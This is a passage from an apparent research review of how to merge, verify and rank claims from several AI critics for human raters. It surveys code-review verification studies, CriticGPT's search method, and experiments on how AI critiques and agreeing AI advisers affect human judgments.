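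Agreement among critics can make an aggregator more likely to drop the claim that fits least well with the rest. Lan and colleagues did not let their critics discuss the answer, because a preliminary study had shown that models easily change their critiques after reading others. An aggregator reads all the critiques at once, so it could be influenced in the same way.

A program can easily catch some of these faults if the aggregator has to return a structured list instead of prose. Each original claim gets a number, and the program rejects any result that leaves a number out of both the merged entries and the list of discarded claims. It can also flag any figure in an entry that appears in none of the claims behind it, which would have caught the £115. It can't catch a bad merge or a true claim on the discard list, so the rater should be able to open that list.

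### Checking claims one at a time

Commercial code reviewers rely heavily on verification. In March 2026 Anthropic released Code Review, whose agents verify their findings before ranking them. By the company's own figures, the share of its pull requests that received substantive comments rose from 16% to 54%. Pull requests with more than 1,000 changed lines got findings 84% of the time and averaged 7.5 issues, while those with fewer than 50 got findings 31% of the time and averaged 0.5.

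Anthropic also reports that its engineers marked less than 1% of findings as incorrect. The actual error rate may be higher, since an engineer may ignore a wrong finding without marking it. The announcement gives no figure for how many correct findings the verification agents rejected.

Cursor's Bugbot has moved from voting towards checking. *Bug bot efficiency* describes an early version that took a majority vote over eight passes and removed unwanted categories, such as compiler warnings, before a validator model checked the rest. *Building a better Bugbot*, a summary on the company's forum, reports that Cursor later replaced this fixed sequence with an agent that decides where to look and can call tools. Cursor also changed the prompts, which had tried to restrain the model, so that they now push it to investigate anything suspicious and leave false alarms to later validation.

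Cursor measures success by the resolution rate, the share of reported bugs that developers had fixed by the time they merged the code. The rate rose from about 52% to over 70% over about 40 experiments, and the number of resolved bugs per pull request more than doubled. A later Cursor post by Zhao, *Bugbot now self-improves with learned rules*, reported a rate of 78.13% across 50,310 pull requests, compared with 63.49% for the closest rival. Better models and many other changes contributed, so these figures don't isolate the validator's effect.

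Zhao treats unresolved reports as false positives, which is too simple. In *CodeReviewBench*, Zhang, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), some of whom work for companies that sell code reviewers, studied 518,000 merged pull requests that an AI tool had reviewed. More than half showed no human activity after the review, so a true report could easily go unanswered. In a separate sample of 150 comments, experts judged that 60.7% described real issues. Ranking 11 tools by the experts' accuracy judgments and by how often developers acted on the comments gave fairly similar results (a correlation of 0.69). A resolution rate is therefore a reasonable way to compare tools, but a poor estimate of how many claims are true.

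### What a verification step gains and loses

Experiments that run the same system with and without its check are more informative. Four of them report both precision and recall, and their checks differ in how much evidence a claim needs to pass.

*BitsAI-CR* (2025), a code reviewer from ByteDance, uses one fine-tuned model to write comments and another to accept or reject each one. The filter is meant to remove comments like one that objected to an underscore in a variable name that had none. The test set had 1,397 cases.

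*Towards Practical Defect-Focused Automated Code Review* tested a validator on code changes that had caused costly faults at the video company Kuaishou. The validator rereads the code and scores each merged comment from 1 to 7 on whether it is a nitpick, whether the problem is real and how serious the problem is. Comments with low scores are removed.

*ABSENTIA* (2026) searches web applications for pages that fail to check a user's permissions. Its agents must state the rule the code should enforce, point to the code that enforces it, and write a request that would break the rule.

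*Understanding Implicit Trust Errors in Core Carrier Networks through Multi-Agent Flaw Discovery* (2026) looks for security flaws in mobile-network software. One agent proposes flaws and another compares them with the official technical specification.

| System and check | Precision without and with the check | Recall without and with the check |
|---|---|---|
| *BitsAI-CR*: a second model accepts or rejects | 57.0%, 65.6% | 45.5%, 39.8% |
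| *Towards Practical Defect-Focused Automated Code Review*: a validator rescores (Llama 3.1 405B) | 12.2%, 24.6% | 31.1%, 20.0% |
| *ABSENTIA*: the agent must try to break the rule | 40.5%, 50.8% | one defect's difference out of 30 |
| *Understanding Implicit Trust Errors in Core Carrier Networks through Multi-Agent Flaw Discovery*: comparison with the specification | 36.7%, 65.5% | 68.2%, 68.2% |

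The two checks in which a model only rereads the material and gives its opinion rejected many true claims, about one in eight at ByteDance and more than one in three at Kuaishou. The two that require the model to produce something concrete, either a rule-breaking request or a line of a specification, rejected almost none of the known flaws. This requirement probably leaves the model less room to reject a claim merely because it looks odd, though four studies of different software can't establish a rule.

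In the mobile-network study, which has the clearest result, the comparison kept all 36 true findings (15 known flaws and 21 new ones) and cut false findings from 62 to 19. Another agent then tried to write a working attack for each remaining finding, which cut the false ones to 12 without losing any true ones. But when the researchers gave that agent all 22 known flaws, it produced valid attacks for only 19, so a rule that hides every claim without a working attack will sometimes hide a real flaw.

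*ABSENTIA* measures recall only on defects that someone had already disclosed, so its recall figure can miss the loss of other true reports. If the check cut reports by a third while precision rose from 40.5% to 50.8%, then for every 100 original reports, the number of true ones fell from about 40 to 34. That is a loss of roughly a sixth, even though recall on the known defects hardly changed. A developer should therefore also read a sample of the rejected claims.

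Results depend heavily on which model does the checking. Kuaishou's researchers tried five models, each of which checked its own work:

| Model in every role | Key bugs found without and with the validator | False alarm rate without and with the validator |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 26.7%, 26.7% | 91.1%, 87.1% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 31.1%, 20.0% | 87.8%, 75.4% |
| Qwen2 72B | 40.0%, 26.7% | 91.2%, 90.6% |
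| Command R+ | 20.0%, 4.4% | 93.0%, 85.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 20.0%, 2.2% | 84.4%, 37.0% |

Qwen2 lost a third of its detected bugs while barely reducing false alarms, and Llama 3.1 70B rejected nearly every true comment. The percentages are consistent with a test set of 45 faults, so each row depends on only a few bugs. The models also date from 2024, and current ones should do better. In other runs, a strong validator paired with a smaller reviewer sometimes matched or beat one model in both roles, which suggests spending money on the validator. The researchers traced wrongly rejected comments to mistakes passed on from earlier stages, slightly wrong line numbers, input limits and random variation in the scores.

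The results also depend on whether the checker gives its verdict before or after its reasons. On 400 further examples, ByteDance's filter rejected 55% of the comments when it gave its verdict first, with a precision of 77.1% and a recall of 69.0%. When it reasoned first, it rejected 30%, with a precision of 65.8% and a recall of 81.8%, but took 31 seconds per comment rather than 1.7. ByteDance chose the faster version because it cared more about precision. A rater who spends an hour on one answer can wait half a minute, and would usually prefer the version that misses fewer flaws.

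### Rejecting a claim takes more proof than confirming it

One example is enough to confirm that a program has a bug, but rejecting the claim requires ruling out every case in which the bug could occur. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III*, give an example from Android's sound software. The code checks that a number is no larger than 16 before using it to step through a list of 16 items, but a huge negative number supplied by a user also passes the check. When the program converts that number to a smaller format, it becomes 17, and the code writes past the end of the list. A model-based filter and a human reviewer had both dismissed the warning about this bug.

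The researchers collected 200 warnings from automatic bug detectors, 40 of them confirmed bugs and 160 false alarms. They compared filters in which a model makes the final decision with their own system, Evident, which limits the model to a supporting role. The model writes a small program that recreates the setting of the suspicious code, and automatic checks make sure this program does not exclude inputs an attacker could use. A conventional analysis tool then works out whether any possible input can cause the error. Evident removes a warning only if the tool rules the error out, and keeps it if anything fails or remains unresolved.

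With GPT-5.5, Evident removed 102 of the 160 false alarms and none of the 40 bugs, so a person would have had 98 warnings to read instead of 200. The filters that let GPT-5.5 decide removed more false alarms and were 2.0 to 5.5 points more accurate overall, but they also removed between 11 and 18 of the bugs. A developer who chose the most accurate system would therefore have lost more than a quarter of the bugs.

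Few claims about an essay or a piece of advice can be proved this way, but the same default applies. The checker should remove a claim only when it can point to something that refutes the claim, and pass the rest to the rater marked as unverified. It would remove Critic C's claim that the loan total should use compound interest, because the user's question specifies simple interest. It would keep a vague complaint about the answer's tone but place it low on the list.

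How strict the filter should be also depends on whether a person will check its output. *HALLMARK* (2026), a study of tools that look for invented citations, recommends a tool with high recall when a person will check the flags afterwards or when a missed fabrication is far worse than an extra flag. When flaws are rare and reviewers are short of time, it recommends keeping false alarms low. If 2% of citations are invented, only about 16% of even the best tool's flags are right. A rater who sees every claim will check the flags, which favours a lenient filter as long as the list stays short enough to read.

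### A checker with the critics' blind spots

A checker can't recover a flaw that every critic missed. Zhang and colleagues found that 20 review tools all missed the same 6 of 136 issues that experts had labelled. A checker may also fail to notice a false claim that the critics share. *SWR-Bench* examined 100 false reports from one reviewer and attributed 48 to ignoring the surrounding code and 13 to missing a project's conventions. In one case the reviewer warned that a value might have the wrong type, although the same pull request had just created it with the right one. A second model that reads the same excerpt could make the same mistake.

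Giving the checker more information helps more than adding another opinion. It needs the user's question, the whole answer and, where possible, a calculator, a search tool or a way to run the code. It probably shouldn't see how many critics made the claim. Song describes an earlier pilot in which a worker, a verifier and a director reviewed in turn. The later reviewers could read the earlier conclusions and merely confirmed them. Song does not rely on that pilot, but its result is a good reason to have the checker reach a verdict before it sees the others' conclusions.

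### Scoring and ranking

A scoring model selects from the critic's output without rewriting it. McAleese and colleagues used one in Force Sampling Beam Search, a 2024 method for setting how many claims a critique contains. They started with a reward model that predicts how contractors would rank critiques for overall quality.

1. Force the critic to begin by quoting a passage from the answer, so that it has to comment on something specific. Generate four versions.
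2. Score the four with the reward model and keep the best two.
3. Force each of the two to quote another passage and comment on it, and generate four continuations of each, eight in all.
4. Score them, keep the best two and repeat, for four rounds in total. This produces 4 + 8 + 8 + 8 = 28 critiques of different lengths.
5. From all 28, choose the critique with the highest total of reward score + λ × number of quoted passages.

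The length bonus λ sets the balance between coverage and false claims. Suppose a critique with two comments has a reward score of 1.5 and one with four comments has a score of 1.1. With λ = 0.1 the totals are 1.7 and 1.5, so the search picks the shorter critique. With λ = 0.3 they are 2.1 and 2.3, so it picks the longer one. The search accepts an extra comment if it lowers the reward score by less than λ. The researchers tried four settings, averaging two, three, four and five comments per critique, and made the four-comment setting the default for CriticGPT, the critic they tested with human contractors.

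A larger bonus made critiques more comprehensive but also led to more invented bugs and nitpicks. The method's main advantage is that developers can adjust this tradeoff without retraining the critic. With ordinary ChatGPT, a weaker critic, the search improved coverage but never reached high precision.

The method picks one whole critique from several drafts by the same critic. Applied unchanged to several critics, it would have to choose between critic A's and critic B's critiques of the loan answer, and either choice would lose a flaw that the other critic found. Scoring single claims would avoid this, but a reward model trained on whole critiques may not score them well. Because the reward model learns from contractors' rankings, it may also undervalue an obscure but correct claim that contractors could not confirm.

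Scores are also useful for deciding which answers raters should look at first. When McAleese and colleagues prioritised answers whose critiques had high reward scores, raters were more likely to find a problem, and the critiques contained fewer invented problems.

Severity labels are an easier way to rank claims, because critics already supply them. Song's data show how much a rater would gain from reading only the claims with the more serious labels. The table applies Song's reported label frequencies to 1,480 claims by Claude Opus 4.6 about its own work and 2,759 claims by outside models.

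| Claims the rater reads | Claude: share that are true | Claude: true claims kept | Outside models: share that are true | Outside models: true claims kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 25% | 100% | 28% | 100% |
| Major and critical | 40% | 55% | 33% | 70% |
| Critical only | 56% | 23% | 37% | 20% |

Claude's labels help somewhat. The outside models' labels barely help, since dropping every claim they labelled minor raises precision by five points but also removes 30% of the true claims. Song calls the labels a weak guide to which findings to check first. The shares of claims that are true may be somewhat higher than reported, because real faults that Song had not planted were counted as false.

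Cutting a list at a fixed length relies on the same weak signal. At Kuaishou, a single reviewer (Llama 3.1 405B) found 32.6% of the key bugs when the system kept its ten most serious comments and 17.8% when it kept three, while the false alarm rate fell only from 91.1% to 90.0%. Ordering claims by severity is still sensible, because a serious flaw matters more to the rating if it is real. But claims below a cut-off are about as likely to be true as those above it, so the order doesn't help the rater decide which to believe.

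### Claims that nobody can test

A checker has to rely on judgement for a claim such as "this research plan is unlikely to produce anything useful", which can't be tested with a calculator or a specification. A model's judgement can be much weaker when it has nothing to compare a text with. In another part of *SWR-Bench*, three human experts and Gemini 2.5 Flash each picked the better of two code reviews, for 1,000 pairs. When the model checked the reviews against the corrections that human reviewers had requested, its agreement with the experts (kappa 0.53 to 0.62) was about the same as their agreement with each other (0.56 to 0.63). When it gave each review a mark out of 10 instead, its agreement fell to between 0.31 and 0.45.

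Checking one stated flaw is probably easier than choosing between proposals. Still, if a model agrees with experts 60% of the time and is equally reliable about true and false claims, its approval would multiply the odds that a claim is true by only 1.5, and its objection would divide them by 1.5. That is too little to justify hiding any claim from the rater. The model can instead check the factual part of a claim, such as whether the research plan lacks a control group, and leave the rater to decide how much that matters.

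## Experiments with raters who were given AI critiques

Merging and checking claims is useful only if the resulting list helps the rater judge the answer. A few experiments since 2022 have tested whether AI help improves people's judgments. Nearly all of them used help from a single model, so they are better evidence on whether critiques help at all than on how to combine them.

### Eight critiques from one model

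Saunders and colleagues ran the earliest experiment that comes close to testing a merged list. Raters read a question about a long passage, along with a short summary that answered it, then wrote as many different criticisms of the summary as they could. Some worked alone, and others got a critic's list, which the researchers prepared in four steps.

1. The model wrote eight critiques of the summary, one at each of eight temperature settings between 0 and 1. Each critique pointed out one flaw, so it amounted to a single claim.
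2. The researchers removed duplicates.
3. The model scored how likely each claim was to be valid and helpful. The researchers sorted the list by this score and showed the scores to the rater.
4. The rater could click on a claim to copy it into their own list, and could then edit it.

The list was made by applying the union rule to eight runs of one critic and ranking the results. Raters who saw it wrote about 50% more claims than raters who worked alone, and they edited only 15.3% of the claims they copied. Most of the extra claims were minor, but the number of major and critical ones also rose. Raters with the list took only slightly longer per summary, mainly because they had more to write down.

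A longer list could mean that raters accepted bad claims, since a count doesn't separate valid criticisms from ones that only sound plausible. Saunders and colleagues therefore asked people to write some summaries with a deliberate, subtle flaw and to record what it was. The writers later checked whether raters had found the flaw and judged whether each of their other claims was valid. The last row of the table is calculated from the two rows above it.

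| Summaries with a planted flaw | Rater alone | Rater with the list |
|---|---|---|
| Raters who found the planted flaw | 27% | 45% |
| Valid claims per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Share of claims that were valid | 73% | 71% |
| Invalid claims per summary | about 0.23 | about 0.39 |

The planted flaw exists whatever the critic or the rater thinks, so the rise from 27% to 45% means that the list led raters to real faults. It doesn't prove that they checked the claims, because a rater who copied all eight unread would also get credit whenever the planted flaw was among them. The share of valid claims hardly fell, which is better evidence of checking. Raters who copied everything would probably have had a lower share, because in a separate comparison people found the model's critiques helpful much less often than human ones. The sorting may have helped raters choose valid claims, since it put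 the most promising ones at the top.

Even so, a longer list with the same share of invalid criticisms contains more of them. Training a system on these lists would expose it to about 0.16 more invalid criticisms per summary.

The raters also marked each summary from 1 to 7. For summaries written by the model, raters working alone found something to criticise 54% of the time and gave an average mark of 5.6. Raters who had the list found something to criticise 78% of the time and gave an average mark of 4.9. Nobody knew the correct marks, so the lower ones could be more accurate, or the raters could have marked the summaries down because they had just read a list of complaints.

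The critic was trained on claims written by the same pool of raters, who may have found its style unusually easy to accept. The experiment also had no group that saw fewer than eight critiques and none that saw critiques from a second model, so it can't show whether eight critiques helped raters more than one would have, or whether critiques from a different model would have helped more.

### Editing a critique that is already there

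McAleese and colleagues gave contractors a review form that already contained comments from CriticGPT, four on average, which Force Sampling Beam Search had selected. The contractors could keep, delete or edit each comment and add new ones. Other contractors then compared the finished critiques without knowing who had written them. These contractors had a description of a bug that an earlier rater had found in the code.

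Contractors working with CriticGPT wrote more comprehensive critiques than contractors working alone, but not more comprehensive ones than CriticGPT alone. These teams made fewer false claims and nitpicks than CriticGPT, but more than unaided contractors. Judges preferred the teams' critiques to those of unaided contractors in 60.4% of comparisons, and preferred CriticGPT's to those of unaided contractors in 62.8%. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so adding a contractor to CriticGPT did not measurably increase judges' overall preference.

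The contractors' edits help to explain this. They often kept a comment as it was or deleted it, and less often reworded one or added their own. A rater who works this way can remove false claims from a list but is unlikely to add an important flaw that it lacks, which is an argument for showing more claims. This argument may not hold for lists much longer than four comments, because nobody tested these contractors on a list of fifteen.

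Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, tested what happens when the list is as good as it can be. They planted 48 issues in 12 small programs and asked 29 developers to review them. Each developer was to review three programs: one without help, one with a review by ChatGPT, and one with a review that listed every planted issue and nothing else. The developers believed that the perfect review was also automatic. Across the 72 finished reviews, the results were not encouraging:

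- Developers kept 89% of the issues that ChatGPT had reported.
- Those who started from ChatGPT's review found more low-severity issues than those without help, but not more high-severity ones.
- Even the perfect list saved no time, because developers still had to understand each comment and check it against the code.
- With either kind of review, developers concentrated on the lines it mentioned. Developers without one commented on much more varied places.

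The last result matters most for merged critiques, because if a list draws the rater's attention to the places it names, a flaw that every critic missed may become harder to find than with no list. In the loan example, a rater busy checking five claims about interest and months may never ask about the £30 fee. The experiment had only 24 reviews for each kind of help, and most of the planted issues concerned how easy the code was to maintain, so it is weak evidence about serious errors. But it is the only one of these experiments with a perfect list, and it suggests that a better aggregator alone won't remove the problem.

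### When the rater has to pick the right answer

McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that they assume finding more flaws leads to better ratings. They tested this assumption directly once. They sampled many solutions to hard programming problems and paired ones that passed the tests with ones that failed. Contractors had 20 minutes to pick the solution that passed, without running the code. Some also saw a critique of each solution.

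The critiques made no significant difference. McAleese and colleagues suspect this is because they sampled many solutions to find pairs that people found difficult but used only one critique per solution, and the critic couldn't spot the bugs. That is a reason to try several critics, which they did not do. The critic was also an early model without the search procedure, and current models are much better at finding bugs. Still, this result is the clearest sign that a critic can do well on bugs somebody has already found but be of little use on the answers where a rater most needs help.

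Another result looks more favourable. CriticGPT reviewed ChatGPT training answers that one rater had called flawless, most of which were not about code. When it reported a problem, contractors looked at the answer again with the critique, and in 24% of these cases they agreed that the problem substantially lowered the rating. In a separate check without critiques, a second contractor marked down only 6% of "flawless" answers as heavily. Part of the gap comes from selection, because the 24% covers only answers in which CriticGPT had reported a problem. Some contractors may also have accepted false claims, and there is no independent record of the flaws to show how many did.

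Wen and colleagues ran an experiment with human critics that appeared to favour critiques, then repeated it with AI critics. The same annotators answered difficult multiple-choice questions in mathematics and English. They worked alone, with two answers from an AI model, or with two answers and two critiques from the same model. Each critique compared the two answers and argued for a choice. The researchers used a smaller and a larger version of Qwen2.5.

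| Questions and model | Alone | With two AI answers | With two AI answers and two critiques |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, smaller model | 43.8% | 53.1% | 56.3% |
| Mathematics, larger model | 43.8% | 68.8% | 70.3% |
| English, smaller model | 34.4% | 59.4% | 67.2% |
| English, larger model | 34.4% | 67.2% | 64.1% |

Most of the improvement came from seeing the AI's answers. The percentages are consistent with 64 questions per cell. If so, the critiques changed the number of correct choices by two, one, five and minus two, a net gain of six in 256, which could easily be chance. The result is also hard to apply to raters who judge long answers, because these critiques argued for an option and didn't list flaws. No group saw only one critique, and none saw critiques from two different models.

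In their study of confirmation bias, Recchia and colleagues recruited 192 people to answer two-option questions with help from GPT-4, which was right on 75% of them. Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both options. This made no difference to accuracy overall, but it raised accuracy on the questions that the model got wrong. They also reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people with a chatbot had done better than either the chatbot or people alone. They suggest that some of those people had answered when they knew the answer and deferred to the chatbot when they didn't, which requires no skill at judging an AI's reasoning. An experiment on critiques therefore has to compare the assisted rater with the AI's own verdict as well as with the unassisted rater.

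### Evidence, verdicts and the cases left to people

Jain and colleagues made that comparison on 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers. Trained raters had already established whether each sentence was accurate. An AI checker broke each sentence into factual claims, searched the web, chose quotations, reasoned about them and gave a verdict. The majority verdict from 50 runs per sentence was right 87.7% of the time. Individual raters without help were right 75.1% of the time, and a majority vote of several raters was right 80.6% of the time.

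Agreement between the 50 runs determined which sentences needed a person. If more than 62% of the runs agreed, the AI's verdict stood, which left 280 uncertain sentences for human raters. The table shows why this helped. Its figures for the remaining sentences are calculated from the other figures.

| Sentences | AI checker | Majority of raters without help |
|---|---|---|
| 280 uncertain ones | 60.5% | 71.3% |
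| Other 1,638 | about 92% | about 82% |
| All 1,918 | 87.7% | 80.6% |

People beat the AI by almost 11 points on the uncertain sentences and trailed it by about 10 on the rest. The rest made up 85% of the set, so raters who judged every sentence lost far more accuracy relative to the AI than they gained. When raters judged only the uncertain sentences and the AI judged the others, the combined accuracy was 89.3%. Raters who judged every sentence with the AI's help did better than unassisted raters but still worse than the AI alone. An assistant can raise the combined accuracy above the AI's only on sentences where the AI's own verdict is poor.

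Nine groups of raters then tried different forms of help on uncertain sentences, and a tenth group had no help. Each form showed a different selection of the checker's output.

| Help shown | Accuracy of individual raters on the 280 sentences |
|---|---|
| None | 67.3% |
| Search results | 68.7% |
| Search results and selected quotations | 73.3% |
| The same plus reasoning and verdict | 69.8% |
| Two full cases, one for each verdict | 64.9% |

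Only the search results with selected quotations improved accuracy significantly over no help. When the AI's verdict was right, raters with this help scored 79.3%, against 71.3% for those without it. When the verdict was wrong, they scored 64.0% against 61.5%, so the help did no harm. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to about 86% when the AI was right, but lowered it significantly when the AI was wrong. Showing two opposing cases made little difference. This was by far the longest text, and the researchers think raters may have ignored it.

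This result may be due to chance, because even if none of the nine forms of help worked, at least one would differ this much from the baseline roughly one time in five. The researchers then collected more ratings with the quotations and reported that combined accuracy rose from 89.3% to 91.3%. But the 89.3% came from the first round, while the 91.3% came from a later round that was open to people who had already practised. In a still later round, raters without help had improved from 75.1% to 82.7% on the full set. Combined accuracy was then 90.3% without help and 90.5% with quotations, and the fullest form of help made raters less accurate on the uncertain sentences than raters without help (70.0% against 74.1%). Practice may therefore explain much of the two-point gain. The researchers also chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences on which they measured its benefit.

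A critic's claim that something is wrong is already a verdict, and raters relied too much on verdicts. So the most useful lesson for a rater with several critics is probably that each claim should come with something the rater can check, such as a quotation, a calculation or a line from the user's question. Jain and colleagues did not test claims of this kind, and they studied single sentences, so raters could not overlook a flaw in another paragraph.

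### The missing experiment

No experiment published by December 2026 appears to compare raters who saw one critic with raters who saw several different ones, or the union rule with the intersection rule, using human raters. Several studies come close in one respect. Kim and colleagues showed 45 scientists criticisms by three different models, but the scientists graded the criticisms and did not use them to rate a paper. They judged 60.0% of GPT-5.2's criticisms favourably on every measure, against 48.2% for the best-rated human reviewer. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) varied the number of AI advisers between one, three and five, but the advisers made predictions instead of pointing out flaws. *We Fixed the Scorer First* (Kwon, 2026) compared one and two passes of AI code review on planted defects, without human raters.

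An experiment that filled the gap would need at least six groups, or arms.

| Arm | List the rater sees | What the arm adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | the rater's own ability |
| 2 | one run of the strongest critic | the effect of any AI critique |
| 3 | three runs of that critic, union | the effect of more runs |
| 4 | three different critics, including the strongest, union | the effect of variety |
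| 5 | the same three critics, claims with two votes | the effect of a moderate filter |
| 6 | the same three critics, intersection | the effect of a strict filter |

Without arm 3, the researchers could not tell whether three different critics helped because they were different or because there were three of them. They should merge the claims in the same way in every arm and hide the number of votes behind each entry, because visible agreement can sway raters by itself. All the arms should run at the same time with equally practised raters, because Jain and colleagues' raters improved quickly.

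Half of the answers should contain known flaws and half should contain none. If all the answers were flawed, an arm that makes raters reject everything would score well. Which arm is best may also depend on how common flaws are, as it did with Dong's larger panel of critics. The researchers should therefore report how often raters reject flawed answers and how often they reject clean ones, so that a developer can apply both rates to the mix of answers its own raters see.

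*FindTheFlaws*, by Recchia and colleagues, provides suitable material. It contains long solutions in medicine, mathematics, science, coding and the constructed language Lojban. Experts confirmed that some are correct and marked the errors in others. Current models may have seen these solutions in training, so new ones would be safer. Researchers could, for example, take an answer that experts have confirmed as correct, add a flaw to a copy, and show each rater only one of the two versions.

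The way people plant flaws can bias the comparison. The contractors who planted bugs for McAleese and colleagues had to check that a critic missed each one in at least one of three attempts. This made the bugs suitably subtle, but in a test of several critics it would put that critic at a disadvantage. The planted flaws should come from people or programs with no link to any of the critics, and should include omissions, like the missing fee, as well as wrong steps. Some answers should also have natural flaws that experts found without AI help, because the planted bugs in that study were harder to catch and more severe than natural ones.

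**What to measure.** The main outcome should be whether the rater's verdict or mark matches the known truth. Several others would help to explain it:

- whether the rater can state the real flaw, since a rater can reject a bad answer for a bad reason;
- how many false claims the rater accepts;
- how many flaws the rater finds that are not on the list, which would test the narrowing of attention that Tufano and colleagues saw;
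- the time per answer;
- how far raters differ from one another.

Developers often average several raters, so it matters whether a shared list of critiques makes raters' scores more alike. In *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people who rated a conference paper from the same AI critique gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6, while the original reviewers had given 3, 6, 6 and 8. Four people are too few to establish an effect. But if a shared list makes scores more alike, averaging them will remove fewer errors, and the raters' agreement will be easy to mistake for accuracy.

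The ground truth has to come from people who worked without the critics. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), an experiment with 410 annotators, those who saw a model's suggested labels moved their own labels towards them. Grading models against those labels raised F1 on some labels by as much as 0.56. Ground truth from raters who saw critiques would be biased in the same way. The analysis should also include the result a developer would get with no rater, for example by rejecting every answer with at least one claim left on its list.

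Suppose raters find the planted flaw 45% of the time with one critic and 55% of the time with three. If every rating were independent, an experiment would need about 390 ratings of flawed answers per arm to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. However, ratings of the same answer are correlated. If six raters judge each answer in each arm and their results have a correlation of 0.2, the formula behind the effective number of judges multiplies the requirement by 1 + 5 × 0.2 = 2. Each arm then needs 780 ratings of flawed answers, or 130 flawed answers with six ratings each. With 130 clean answers as well and six arms, the total is 9,360 ratings. This estimate is cautious because using the same answers in every arm cancels some of the noise.

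In Kwon's results, two blind passes found 22 of 24 planted defects and one pass found 14, a difference that looked significant (p = 0.017). After Kwon allowed for repeated runs on the same case, p rose to 0.0625, and a further correction for making four comparisons left none of them significant. Six arms give 15 possible pairs, so the researchers should name the one or two most important comparisons before they start. Arm 4 against arm 3 and arm 4 against arm 6 would be sensible choices.

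The rater time needed depends almost entirely on the task. Jain and colleagues' raters judged about 14 sentences an hour. At that pace, 9,360 ratings would take roughly 660 hours, about a third of the time their ten groups used. McAleese and colleagues' contractors spent fifty minutes on a piece of code, and the same design would take 7,800 hours at that rate. Short factual answers would therefore be a practical place to start, though a list of several claims may matter most for long answers.

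Saunders and colleagues published the claims that their raters saw, the ones they copied, their marks and the planted flaws. Without recruiting new raters, a researcher could use these records to work out which planted flaws would have disappeared from the list if it had included only claims that appeared in several of the eight runs. The records can't show how raters would have behaved with the shorter list.

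## How raters respond when AI advisers agree or disagree

A merged list can show how many critics made each claim. If critic A's false claim about the loan, that the calculation is wrong unless the yearly rate is first converted to a monthly one, is marked "made by 3 of 3 critics", the rater will probably read this as three separate checks with the same result. But critics that learned from much the same text may share the same mistaken habit, so three votes from frontier models can be little more evidence than one independent vote.

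Conformity is people's tendency to move their judgements towards a group's. It is informational when people take the group's agreement as evidence, and normative when they want to fit in. Either way, a rater who conforms is no longer an independent check on the critics. The closest evidence comes from people who received predictions, opinions or arguments from several AIs, not lists of flaws.

### Panels of one, three and five advisers

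The most direct test is *More Isn't Always Better*, by Yuta Tsuchiya and Yukino Baba. Its 348 participants, recruited from a Japanese crowdsourcing site, each made 50 yes-or-no predictions from short profiles of real people. Depending on their group, they predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether a speed-dater would want to see a partner again. They gave an initial answer, read the advice of one, three or five AIs in turn, and gave a final answer.

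The advisers were decision trees, simple programs that make a prediction by checking details of the profile in sequence. All the trees for a task came from one collection trained on the same 500 cases, and each was right on 35 of the 50 questions (70%). GPT-4o wrote a short explanation of the main reasons for each tree's prediction. Before seeing any advice, participants were right 64% of the time.

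On the income task, people with three advisers were right 73.7% of the time, compared with 70.6% for people with one. On the dating task, the median scores were 68% with three advisers and 64% with one. Panel size made no significant difference on the reoffending task, and people with five advisers did not do significantly better than people with one on any task.

These gains amount to one or two questions out of 50. If the advisers' errors had been independent, a majority of three would have been right 78% of the time and a majority of five 84%. The trees shared their training data, so the real majorities were probably less accurate. Each group had only 26 to 32 people, so the experiment could also have missed a modest benefit from five advisers.

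### What unanimous advice did

Tsuchiya and Baba measured how participants responded when their first answer differed from the panel's majority. There were only two options, so either the participant or the majority was right. Switching is how often participants changed to the majority's answer. Correct self-reliance is how often participants who were right at first kept their answer. The opposite case is how often participants who were wrong at first switched to the majority's answer. The table gives the results for panels of three.

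| After a disagreement with the panel | Panel | Income | Reoffending | Dating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switched to the majority's answer | unanimous | 84% | 56% | 63% |
| | two against one | 44% | 28% | 35% |
| Kept their own right answer | unanimous | 21% | 42% | 32% |
| | two against one | 60% | 75% | 65% |
| Accepted the panel's right answer | unanimous | 90% | 54% | 59% |
| | two against one | 46% | 31% | 37% |
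| Right in the end | unanimous | 57% | 53% | 57% |
| | two against one | 51% | 47% | 48% |

On the income task, people gave up a right answer about four times out of five when all three advisers disagreed with it. They still did slightly better after unanimous advice (last two rows), because the right answers they accepted from the advisers made up for the ones they gave up.

The table overstates the effect of agreement, because Tsuchiya and Baba did not assign agreement at random. They sorted the questions afterwards by how the trees had voted, and trees tend to agree on easy questions. Cases where the whole panel was wrong were also uncommon, so the figures for correct self-reliance are based on relatively few answers.

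Panels of five show how quickly the pull of a majority weakens.

| Share who switched to the majority's answer | Income | Reoffending | Dating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five against none | 88% | 67% | 65% |
| Four against one | 74% | 38% | 42% |
| Three against two | 30% | 21% | 28% |

Participants switched their answers significantly less often on the reoffending and dating tasks when one adviser dissented. Their accuracy still rose on all three tasks after they read four-to-one advice. After three-to-two advice, accuracy did not rise significantly on any task, and confidence fell significantly on two. Tsuchiya and Baba think close splits confused people and that this explains why five advisers were no better than three.

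The people who gave up right answers matter more to a developer than the averages suggest, because one reason to have a rater is to catch cases in which every critic is wrong.

### Second opinions on an AI's verdict

One extra opinion can also change how much people trust an AI. In *Does More Advice Help?*, Lu, Wang and Yin (2024) asked 428 crowdworkers to decide whether each of 20 film reviews was positive or negative. Everyone saw the verdicts of a model that was right on 15 of the 20. Three of the four groups also saw another worker's verdict on each review, which matched the model's about 77% of the time in one group, 50% in another and 30% in the third. Participants did not record an answer before seeing the advice.

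Lu and colleagues measured over-reliance as how often people followed the model when it was wrong, and under-reliance as how often they rejected it when it was right. In all three groups, second opinions reduced over-reliance but increased under-reliance, and accuracy did not change significantly. In the group whose peers agreed most often with the model, over-reliance fell by 12 percentage points and under-reliance rose by 6. The model was right three times as often as it was wrong, so the added under-reliance cancelled out the gain from less over-reliance. At these rates, a second opinion would improve accuracy only if the model were right less than about two thirds of the time.

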